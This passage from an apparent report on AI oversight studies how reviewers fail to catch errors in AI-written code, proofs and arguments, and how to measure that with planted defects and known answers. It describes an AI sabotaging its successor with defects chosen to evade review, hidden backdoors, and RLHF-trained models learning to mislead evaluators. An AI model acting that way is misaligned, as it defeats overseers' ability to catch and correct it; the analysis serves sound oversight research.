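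Reviewers' performance is a more direct measure of whether oversight fails than the model's capability. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which a developer cannot establish from the model's abilities alone. But a developer can test reviewers on a new model's work only once the model exists, and by then the developer may already have accepted some of that work.

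This suggests defining failure by the reviewers' performance and using the AI's capability to decide when to test them again. The developer then discovers the capability level at which particular reviewers, with particular tools, fall below the minimum performance in a particular domain. Improving the reviewers' training or tools can change that level without changing the minimum.

### How a better model can hide worse review

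A developer that measures performance still has to choose what to count. The obvious candidate is the share of accepted work that is defective, called the residual defect rate, *r*. It depends on the defect rate *p*, which is the share of all outputs that are defective; the detection rate *d*, the share of defective outputs that reviewers catch; and the false-alarm rate *f*, the share of sound outputs that they wrongly reject. Reviewers accept a fraction *p*(1 − *d*) of all outputs that is defective and a fraction (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) that is sound. Dividing the defective part by everything accepted gives:

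*r* = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

In a hypothetical case, AI systems write 10,000 changes to the code that trains new models, and reviewers never reject a sound change, so *f* = 0.

| Defect rate *p* | Detection rate *d* | Defective changes | Caught | Missed | Total accepted | Residual defect rate *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 500 | 400 | 100 | 9,600 | about 1.0% |
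| 5% | 30% | 500 | 150 | 350 | 9,850 | about 3.6% |
| 0.5% | 30% | 50 | 15 | 35 | 9,985 | about 0.35% |
| 0.5% | 0% | 50 | 0 | 50 | 10,000 | 0.5% |

With the original model, a fall in detection from 80% to 30% more than triples the residual defect rate, and the developer has a good chance of noticing. If a better model meanwhile makes a tenth as many errors, the accepted work has about a third as many defects as it did at the start, even though reviewers now miss 70% of them. In the last row, reviewers catch nothing and the accepted work still has half as many defects as when they caught 80%, so a limit based on *r* alone would not show that human evaluation had collapsed.

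A developer cannot work out reviewers' detection rate from the number of defects they catch. If reviewers catch 150 defects in 10,000 changes, there might have been 500 defects and a detection rate of 30%, or about 188 defects and a detection rate of 80%. To measure the rate, the developer needs material in which it already knows where the defects are.

False alarms matter too. Reviewers who reject 30% of changes at random will catch about 30% of the defects, but their detection rate *d* then equals their false-alarm rate *f*, so the formula reduces to *r* = *p* and the accepted work is as defective as the submitted work. A minimum detection rate therefore needs a maximum false-alarm rate, or reviewers could meet the minimum by rejecting nearly everything.

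If a model's work contains fewer and fewer defects, its developer may not need to worry that reviewers are weak at catching common and minor ones. Fewer bugs make a better product, even if the improvement came from the model. But the developer should then credit the model, and find evidence of its reliability that does not come from the same reviewers.

The residual rate, *r*, is a poor measure of rare defects because they barely affect the average. Suppose one of the 10,000 changes contains a backdoor, a hidden means of making the finished model misbehave. Counting only that defect, *r* is about 0.002% if reviewers detect 80% of backdoors and 0.007% if they detect 30%. Both rates are very low, but the chance that the backdoor gets through is 20% in the first case and 70% in the second. The residual rate also gives severe and trivial defects the same weight, so a developer could halve it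 by eliminating spelling mistakes in comments.

Deliberate defects undermine the calculation. The formula uses a single average for *d*, but an AI that wanted to sabotage its successor would choose defects that reviewers tend to miss. It could also keep *p* low by writing faultless code until it had something worth sabotaging. A good record on accidental errors therefore gives little assurance about such an AI, and the detection rate has to come from tests that include defects designed to evade review.

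### The Cognitive Integrity Threshold and the oversight gap

Lin and colleagues define failure by what people understand rather than by results such as detection rates. Their Cognitive Integrity Threshold is the minimum understanding that a person must keep, for a given domain, role and way of using AI, to check an output beyond its surface plausibility, rebuild the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when to stop or call in someone else. Strength in one of these abilities does not make up for weakness in another. A reviewer who can spot a faulty line of training code may be unable to work out why a training run collapsed, and a detection rate would not reveal that weakness.

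To apply the threshold, an organisation writes down what its staff must still understand, how it will check this without AI help, and what failure would look like. In Lin and colleagues' software engineering example, staff must understand the code's assumptions, how it can fail and the trade-offs in its design. The checks include asking them to diagnose deliberately inserted bugs. One sign of failure is that they debug only by handing the problem back to the AI.

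Lin and colleagues also argue that oversight often collapses at a threshold rather than declining in proportion to the AI's capability. While the AI performs normally, it makes up for what people have forgotten, and the loss becomes visible only when something unusual happens. Reviewers' understanding could therefore still erode gradually, even if the consequences arrive all at once. But Lin and colleagues rely on argument and earlier literature, and the curve they draw isn't based on measurements. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* places the limit where overseers can no longer evaluate the AI independently, and explicitly does not treat it as a sharp threshold. The disagreement matters in practice because a developer that expects a sudden collapse should set its limit well short of the point of danger.

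Lin and colleagues answer the objection that the threshold is too abstract to use by saying that the abstraction is intentional and that each domain must supply the details. That is a fair defence of a framework, but it leaves the difficult part to whoever writes the commitment. Lin and colleagues give no numerical level and, as Bodkin and colleagues point out, specify no auditing process with binding consequences.

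Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap in AI research as the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved. Oversight here means understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. They distinguish the oversight an organisation achieves from its capacity for oversight, because a company with excellent reviewers may decide not to use them. The gap can widen when AI produces more work, its errors become harder to notice or each decision carries higher stakes. It can narrow when AI makes fewer mistakes or frees researchers to spend more time on review. Chan and colleagues focus on whether the need for oversight is rising or falling and do not try to quantify it, because people disagree about how much research speed to give up for safety.

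One measure Chan and colleagues propose is the share of AI-generated research outputs with defects, broken down by the kind of review and the severity of the defect. They treat a rise in defects as a sign that the gap is growing. The invented example shows why a fall is harder to interpret, but it would help to record when each defect came to light, as they also propose. The share of defects that escape review is 20% in the first row of the table and 70% in the third, so a developer that traced escaped defects back to the review would see that share rise even as the total fell. This works only for defects that somebody eventually finds, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that existing checks may be better at catching human errors than AI errors.

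The two proposals differ on what should happen as AI improves. Under Chan and colleagues' definition, a more reliable model reduces the need for oversight, so human evaluation could weaken without the gap widening. Lin and colleagues answer that fewer failures give people less practice and make their decline harder to notice, so they would keep the minimum in place. Chan and colleagues' approach seems more sensible for accidental, reversible defects whose frequency the developer can measure independently. Insisting on 80% detection of formatting slips would be wasteful if the model hardly makes any. With possible sabotage, a low measured defect rate does not show that the need for oversight has fallen, because a model that hid its defects well would produce the same low rate. The developer should therefore keep the minimum detection rate for sabotage, however clean the accepted work appears.

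## Where people already cannot reliably evaluate AI output

In some kinds of work, people already fail to evaluate what current models produce, although commitments about human evaluation usually refer to a future model. Mathematicians have received more AI-written proofs than they can check, and programmers in an experiment approved faulty code they felt sure was right. Elsewhere people still judge AI output well, and in parts of mathematics software now does most of the checking.

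### Hundreds of proofs in one day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts form 372 "result families", or groups of related papers (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*). According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and to have solved special cases of another 27%.

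OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that each of these results took, on average, as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Checking them is much slower, since mathematicians typically take months or years to accept a major result. Even if one expert needed only a month to check each family, checking all of them would take 31 years of expert work.

Within a day of publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It revised another 14, in some cases repairing proofs, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos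 matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites an account in Scientific American that credits experts. The 17 affected manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that share does not estimate the error rate, because outsiders had had only a day to read the papers.

Specialists have since reported on small parts of the collection. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, thought seven relevant, and found one formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Others struggled to read the papers. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of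 his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

So far, mathematicians seem to have been unable to evaluate the work in the time available. They may still manage it later, since some of the difficulty comes from bad writing, and OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and promises clearer exposition in future. There is also little sign of false confidence. Most of the mathematicians quoted are withholding judgement, as a good reviewer should with a proof that nobody has checked.

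Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, about the results, and it called at least one of the best-known ones "a serious hallucination". A model's verdict is hard to use when the person asking can't judge the proof either. Until somebody establishes whether that result is right, nobody can tell from her test whether the model caught an error or made one.

Outsiders also lack the information to estimate how often the model is wrong. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. If the model reported failure on nearly all of them, its claimed proofs would deserve more trust than if it had often produced convincing arguments that turned out to be wrong. OpenAI has released statistics on the number of attempts, but it has released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

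### What a formal proof takes over from the reader

Many of the October results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a person or an AI writes an argument in steps small enough for a computer to check. Lean rejects any step that does not follow, so if the whole file passes, with no placeholders for missing steps and no extra assumptions, a reader can accept the theorem without following the argument. People still have to confirm that the theorem in the file is the one they wanted proved.

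That task is easy to underestimate. Suppose someone wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, a famous open problem which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but their code mistakenly defines a prime as 2 or any odd number. Every such even number is 1 plus another odd number, so Lean will accept a very short proof that is logically valid but proves nothing about primes.

Leech and colleagues reported that 42% of the October results had a complete Lean proof, and the repository still gave about that figure in late November. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives the share as about a third. According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed by 10 October that the formal statements matched the original problems, so even the machine-checked results still depended on unfinished human work. For results without a complete Lean proof, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026),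 a specialist's index to part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, shows another gap in human evaluation. In September the company announced that a fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth force, can develop a singularity in finite time, where the solution breaks down. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for resolving the problem and poses it in four versions. OpenAI claimed to have proved the two that amount to a disproof. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that as many as 10,000 agents worked on the problem for about 88 hours, and that the Lean verification took another 17.

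In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's written proof with its Lean code and found that they do not correspond. They illustrate the danger with a true school-level claim, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave a chatbot an argument for it that wrongly factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. The chatbot worked out the correct factors and returned a valid proof, which a reader could mistake for verification of the original argument.

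The mismatches in OpenAI's work are subtler. One estimate in the paper controls a function using four additional derivatives of the input, whereas the closest Lean result needs five, so it is weaker. The code also proves another bound by a different argument, and its version depends on a quantity that the paper's version leaves out. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

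OpenAI's theorem therefore has strong support, but the paper meant to explain it still needs ordinary peer review. The theorem does not settle whether a fluid can break down with nothing pushing it. The mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster claimed on 20 November that it can, but Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported five days later that they had not yet released a numerical certificate their proof depends on.

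Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully into code is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. This rules out a method that works for every text, but it doesn't prevent a specialist from comparing one theorem with one Lean statement, which is the check a particular result needs.

### Certified but not understood

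On the same day, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof, developed with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The formal version is about 17 million lines long. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a day later two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof. Two independent tools had confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the library's existing statement of the hypothesis. One later press report said no outsider had checked the statement, but Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* had already described the proof as certified.

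Alpöge admits that he does not fully understand the proof. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" and that his summary of Claude's parts of the argument might make no sense. Mathematicians took a day to establish whether the theorem is true, but they do not yet follow the proof, so they have evaluated it only if evaluation does not require following it.

A developer whose commitment covers such work has to choose between these standards, and the choice should depend on what it will do with the result. A team can use the certificate if it only wants to rely on a theorem, but it needs somebody who understands the method if it wants to build on it or know when it will stop working.

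People can also disagree about whether a verified statement is the right one. In October OpenAI announced a proof concerning Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists checked that the Lean code corresponded to the problem and declared itself satisfied, but said it did "not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. The mathematician Peter Woit objected in a blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, that OpenAI had proved only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem excludes. His tone is hostile, but his objection is specific, and Lean cannot settle it because it concerns what the problem requires.

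The main achievement of formal proof stands despite these limits. Quanta Magazine reports that in September Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in about 13 million lines of code, and that by November the company could do it in 30 hours. Experts concluded that the formalisation worked. A Meta paper in May had claimed to formalise 26 textbooks, but it was full of errors, and experts concluded that its formalisation did not work. Experts could therefore tell a good formalisation from a bad one, although nobody could read either in full.

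Formal checking also provides a baseline for how many errors human review misses. When the startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages, it reported 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers that humans had written and reviewed. If a commitment counted any missed error as a failure of human evaluation, human evaluation of mathematics would have failed long before AI.

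Whether formal proof can replace human checking elsewhere depends mostly on whether anyone can state precisely what is to be proved. Engineers can do this for the claim that a sorting program returns its input in order, but nobody has an equally precise statement of "this change to the training code does what we asked and contains no sabotage". Formalising a proof can also take a lot of work, though the amount is falling. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gives the example of an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalised. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) says that the correctness of research-level proofs is hard to establish without expert review, and this is still true of proofs that have no formal version.

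### Programmers who checked and still missed the defect

False confidence is clearest in the programming experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*, where participants left 43 of 71 silent defects unfixed. Lack of effort does not fully explain this, because in 65 of the 71 attempts participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory tests, such as running the code on their own input or questioning the agent.

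| Where the attempt ended | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory tests alone | 6 |
| Did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect, but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In the billing task, participants had to total a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal the error, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with one approved charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero. An ordinary programmer could write that test but would have to think of refunds first, and many participants stopped after checks that could never have found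 the error.

In the first of two rounds, participants were almost as confident when they had missed the silent defect (4.12 out of 5 on average) as when they had fixed it (4.30). The researchers then showed them how their first three solutions had done. In the second round, participants fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, but their average confidence when they missed one fell only slightly, to 3.94. Some of the improvement may have come from practice with the set-up.

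Participants did much better with defects that made the provided tests fail and came with a comment exposing the problem. A visible failure may also have made them more careful for a while. They fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 attempts when it came right after a visible failure, compared with one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 attempts came from six people, so the result is only suggestive. If it holds for professional reviewers, a more reliable model would give them fewer of the visible failures that keep them alert.

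Some participants said they had checked less because the tasks felt unimportant. Professional reviewers have more to lose, but they also face longer code and tighter schedules. Nothing in the study suggests that participants would still have failed with better guidance on what to test.

### Being persuaded and being wrong

Persuasion is harder to classify. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Someone could take this as proof that people can no longer evaluate what AI tells them.

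If an AI persuades people to donate to a charity, it doesn't follow that they failed to evaluate its argument, because changing one's mind is sometimes the correct response to an argument. A person who gives to an effective charity after hearing accurate facts about it has evaluated the case well. There is no answer key for whether someone should donate, so the amount raised cannot show how many donors made a mistake. Human canvassers also persuade people to donate, and nobody takes that as evidence that donors can't judge arguments.

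To test whether people can evaluate an AI system's arguments, researchers would have to vary whether the claims it defends are true. They could randomly assign the system to defend correct or incorrect answers to factual questions, then compare how far listeners moved towards each. If listeners moved much further towards the correct answers, they would still be telling good arguments from bad ones, however persuasive the system was. If they moved about as far towards the incorrect answers, the system's arguments would no longer be helping them find the truth.

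The persuasion result is therefore a warning about how evaluation could fail. It matters most for debate and similar oversight methods, which need true claims to be easier to defend than false ones. A system that can persuade an audience of either side would remove that advantage, but greater skill in persuasion doesn't establish that this has happened.

### When mistaken approval becomes training data

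A mistaken approval does more damage in training than in a single review, because the model learns from it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback and asked people to judge the answers within a few minutes. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, but training made them better at convincing the evaluators and no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by 24.1 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18.3 points on programming problems.

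This is false confidence under time pressure, and the training helped produce it. A developer watching only the approval ratings would have seen progress. The experiment used models that are now old and evaluators with limited time, so its percentages aren't estimates for current systems, but the mechanism doesn't depend on those details.

Later research concerns ordinary users more than professional raters. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* reviews work in which people preferred and trusted sycophantic models, which validate users more often than human judges of the same situations do. It also cites a study of real conversations with Claude in which users rated exchanges favourably even though their beliefs, values or actions had drifted further from reality. The review warns that a developer who trains on such feedback could reinforce weak oversight. This evidence is less direct than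 an experiment with known answers, since a user may enjoy flattery while recognising it as flattery. It does show that people outside the laboratory can rate AI output highly without evaluating it correctly.

### Where people still judge well

Experts can still reject AI work that falls short. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

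This is useful counter-evidence because the work was open-ended research, which people might expect to be hardest to judge. But the original authors were unusually well prepared, because they had already worked on the same questions and knew which experiments mattered and which explanations had failed. Most reviewers of AI-written research will not have done the project first.

Two rejections are also weak evidence of how well the authors can tell good work from bad, since a reviewer who rejected everything would have given the same verdicts. To estimate their reliability, researchers would need to show them sound and unsound work without revealing which was which. Even then, authors who caught crude flaws might miss subtler ones in a stronger model's work.

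People can evaluate a result more reliably when it is easy to check, even if it was hard to find. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that a fifth power can never be the sum of fewer than five other fifth powers. In 1966 two mathematicians refuted the conjecture with one equation: 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Anyone with a calculator can confirm it without knowing how they found it. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 October results, or 21%. Some may be hard to verify, because it can take a long argument to show that an object has the properties claimed. But when a computation settles the matter, people can check the result even if the AI is more skilled than they are.

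Much useful work has some property that is easy to check. A reviewer can time a program that is supposed to be faster, or see whether a prediction comes true. But a check covers only what it measures. A faster program may still leak data, and passing tests misled many participants in *Looks Fine to Me*. Even an answer key can contain errors. An easy check protects reviewers when it measures the property they care about, or when they keep in mind that it measures something else.

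### What uneven failure means for a commitment

One model produced all of the October manuscripts, yet a computer has verified every step of some, while specialists have tried and failed to read others. These results differ in the available means of checking. They don't fit the assumption behind a single future failure level, which is that people can evaluate AI output below some capability and cannot above it. A developer that had named "research-level mathematics" as its point of failure would have put the certified proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the same category as an unreadable manuscript with no formal version.

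More capable AI can make its own output easier to evaluate. Between Meta's faulty textbooks in May and Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem in September, AI systems became much better at writing formal proofs, and mathematicians gained a way to verify arguments that they could not have read in a lifetime. Judged only by AI capability, mathematics would have seemed closer to the level at which human evaluation fails, even though people had become better able to evaluate proofs of theorems they can state precisely.

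A supporter of one general level could reply that developers should set that level by the weakest domain, since one undetected failure may be enough to cause harm. Taken literally, this would mean that AI has already passed the level and that developers must stop using human evaluation even where it works. Some people would welcome a general halt for other reasons. But silent defects in short Python functions are a poor reason to distrust a counterexample that someone has checked with a calculator, so the risk of one undetected failure is not a reason to prefer one level to several.

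The same evidence counts against the objection that nobody can yet measure the failure of human evaluation. *Looks Fine to Me* used only 36 volunteers and a set of short tasks to estimate how many defects people missed, how confident they were, and at what stage their checking failed. These estimates are rough and do not apply to a company's specialists. But a developer could run the same kind of test on its own staff and code, with more cases, and learn more about its reviewers than it can from the absence of accidents.

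Mathematics offers a way to measure how well specialists evaluate AI output without staging an experiment. OpenAI has said it will add Lean proofs to its repository as it obtains them. Before a proof arrives, specialists could record whether they think the written argument is correct and how sure they are, and researchers could later compare those verdicts with what the formalisation revealed. They would also need to check how the formal proof was made, because an AI system may silently fix a faulty argument, as the chatbot's repair of the bad factorisation showed. A valid Lean file would therefore not prove that a sceptical specialist had been wrong, and a missing file would not show whether the specialist was right.

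Where people already cannot reliably evaluate AI output, a commitment that takes effect only with a future model comes too late, and the developer needs rules for the work it accepts now. For AI-written mathematics, it could treat an unformalised proof as a lead worth investigating. No other work would depend on the proof until either specialists had accepted the argument or outsiders had confirmed that a formal statement expresses the intended claim. For code, the developer could require reviewers to name the failure they were looking for and show a test that would have revealed it. Under that rule, the 23 attempts in *Looks Fine to Me* that ended with generic checks would not have counted as reviews.

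## Indicators based on planted errors and known answers

An assessor can measure how many errors reviewers miss by planting errors in the work, by using questions with established answers, or by giving non-experts a task and having experts mark the result. A commitment can use the score from any of these methods as its indicator. All three depend on someone knowing the right answer, and fewer people will know it as AI systems take on harder work.

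### Planting errors in work under review

In the invented example, where AI systems write the code for training new models, a test would go like this:

1. An outside assessor draws a random sample of changes from the ordinary review queue.
2. The assessor writes a defect into some of them, and uses a hidden test to confirm that each defect breaks a stated requirement but passes the checks reviewers can see.
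3. Reviewers handle the changes with their usual deadlines and tools, without knowing which ones the assessor altered.
4. The assessor records whether they rejected, referred or accepted each altered change, and how confident they were.
5. The assessor also counts how many unaltered changes they rejected.
6. The assessor removes every planted defect before anyone uses the code.

The commitment must define what counts as catching a defect. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), an AI reviewer running on Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 28 faulty patches, although 16 of those reviews mentioned the defect. Those 16 reviews should not count as catches, because the faulty code still goes into use. The detection rate should count only rejections and referrals to someone who can resolve the doubt.

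Step 5 matters because reviewers can catch more defects just by rejecting more of everything. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested AI reviewers on short Python programs. One of them, reading each program eight times, flagged 30% of the defective programs and 16% of the correct ones. Dong then added one sentence to its instructions, telling it to look for what the visible tests did not cover. On a subset of 56 defective programs, this raised the number flagged in a single reading from 10 to 25. The reviewer may also have flagged more correct programs, but the sample was too small to be sure. People may respond less strongly to one sentence than a model does, but a developer should still give human reviewers the same instructions in the test as in ordinary work.

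The developer can use the test's detection rate and the number of genuine defects that reviewers caught to estimate how many genuine defects the work contained. This assumes that genuine defects are as easy to catch as planted ones, which may well be false.

### How many planted errors a test needs

Suppose the failure level in the invented example is 75% instead of 80%, and reviewers catch 48 of 60 planted errors. They score 80%, which looks like a pass. But with a different 60 errors of the same difficulty they would probably have scored a little more or less, so their true detection rate could be some way from 80%. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives a range of plausible true rates. With a score of *p*, *n* planted errors and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs between:

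[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval for the true detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 48 | about 68% to 88% |
| 600 | 480 | about 77% to 83% |
| 600, as ten variations on each of 60 ideas | 480 | about 72% to 86% |
| 12, all of them backdoors | 12 | about 76% to 100% |

With 60 errors, the interval extends well below 75%, so the test cannot show that the reviewers are above the limit. A team with a true rate of 70% would score 75% or better about one time in four with 60 errors, but less than one time in 200 with 600 errors.

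Writing ten variations on each of 60 ideas is an easy way to produce 600 planted errors, but a reviewer who misses one variation will probably miss others. If results within each group of ten have a correlation of 0.5, the 600 errors give only as much information as about 109 independent ones, and the interval again includes 75%. Dong accounts for this correlation by treating all solutions to the same problem as one group.

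Detection rates for rare and serious defects are even harder to estimate. Reviewers who catch all 12 planted backdoors could still have a true detection rate as low as 76%.

Large tests also take time. Suppose a team reviews 50 changes a day and the assessor plants an error in one change out of 20. The team sees an average of 2.5 planted errors a day, so a test with 60 errors takes 24 working days and a test with 600 takes 240, or about a year. By then the developer will probably have replaced the model. Planting an error in every fifth change would shorten the larger test to 60 days, but reviewers who keep finding errors may start to look harder than they normally would. A company with several teams could pool their results, but a good average might hide a very weak team.

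### Judging answers that somebody has already settled

In a test with known answers, the assessor collects questions already settled independently, for example by a formal proof, a repeated experiment, or engineers later confirming and fixing a bug. The AI system answers them. Without seeing the answer key, reviewers mark each answer right or wrong and state their confidence, and the assessor compares their verdicts with the key. The main advantage over planting errors is that the errors are the AI's own.

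Overall accuracy can be misleading. If the AI answers 75% of the questions correctly, a reviewer who accepts every answer scores 75% without catching any errors. The assessor should therefore report both the share of wrong answers that reviewers rejected and the share of right answers that they rejected.

A developer can also take known answers from the history of its own code. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. In half of the tasks a human reviewer had caught the bug before the change went in, and in the other half someone found it only afterwards. Because this design fixes the human detection rate at 50%, it shows what reviewers tended to miss but not how good they were overall. Compared with AI reviewers, people did worse on severe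 bugs and better on code that would be hard to maintain. Yang and colleagues recommend that developers build similar tests from their own projects. A developer that did so for AI-written training code would learn which defects its reviewers let through, except for bugs that nobody has found yet.

### Sandwiching

Sandwiching gets its name from the model's position between two groups of people, non-experts who cannot do a task reliably and experts who can judge it well. The non-experts use the model and the oversight method being tested to reach the best answers they can. They get no help from the experts, who mark the results at the end. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the measure as the gap between the model's performance under non-expert and expert supervision. The non-experts stand in for today's experts in the future, when AI may outperform them too.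 For example, engineers from another field could review changes to training code with an AI assistant, and senior engineers with plenty of time could then mark their verdicts.

In the initial experiment, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman and colleagues, 2022), people who could question a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* (2025) and found a less encouraging explanation for part of the improvement. On factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Many may have simply answered when they knew the answer and trusted the model when they didn't. That strategy can beat both the person and the model without any ability to evaluate the model's answers, but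 it stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows.

### Whether AI assistance makes people better evaluators

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that participants were unlikely to know the answers to, covering law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. In the first, 192 people were told that GPT-3.5 was usually but not always right, and then questioned it. They answered 55% of questions correctly beforehand and 71% afterwards. The model alone scored 75%, so participants would have done better by copying it. In the second, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers and spent about 20 minutes per question researching them online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Those with the list scored 73%, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone again scored 75%. After their research, people in both groups had more confidence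 in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

These models are old and the assistance was simple, so the percentages are a poor guide to current tools. Comparing people's assisted scores with the model's own score is still useful, because an improvement on their unaided scores doesn't show that they add anything to the model's answers. But people who score lower than the model may still be useful. Suppose 75 of the model's 100 answers are right. A person who rejects ten wrong answers and 14 right ones scores 71%, which is worse than accepting everything. Yet only about 20% of the answers that person accepts are wrong, compared with 25% of the model's answers overall. For training code, where missing a defect may do far more harm than rejecting sound code, that person's checking could be very useful.

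Assistance seems to help more when people can check it against something. In an experiment in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), non-experts inspected electronic products using AI advice and a picture of a faultless product. They found 77.7% of defects when the AI explained its advice and 66.4% when it did not. Someone reviewing a new training method has no faultless example to compare it with.

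#### Debate and the gap in ability

Debate is meant to help the judge by having an opponent object to each argument. Recchia and colleagues tried a very simple version, in which some participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. They note that Kenton and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2024 with weak AI models as judges. They also describe a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues that shows why an opponent might be needed. In it, a single AI argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. When that AI was a stronger model, judges agreed with it more often and were less accurate. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites theoretical work on the conditions under which debate remains reliable against obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that is too hard to locate.

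Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how the success of oversight depends on the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. They had AI models oversee other models in four games. In one, a model hides a backdoor in a program and another model inspects the code. They rated the models with Elo, the chess rating system, in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to win about one game in 11. They then fitted lines showing how skill at each game rises with general ability. Oversight could involve a chain of models, in which each model checks a somewhat stronger one and every check must succeed. They estimated the chance of success when the first overseer is 400 points weaker than the final target.

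| Game | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players look for a hidden opponent | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | 10.0% |
| Wargames, a simulated escape from an AI company | 9.4% |

The estimated 51.7% success rate in debate is barely better than no oversight, since a judge who guesses will be right half the time. The estimates are rough because they extrapolate from simple games between models, some of which researchers had told to deceive. Engels and colleagues say that people would often find the backdoors obvious. Still, overseers' chances of success fell as the system they faced became stronger, so a developer has reason to expect that reviewers' scores on one model's work will not apply to the next model's.

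The backdoor game also shows that oversight can succeed less often without a fall in the detection rate. Stronger models won more often because more of their backdoors worked. The working backdoors were no harder to spot, so an assessor who planted only working backdoors would have seen no decline in detection.

#### AI reviewers and critics

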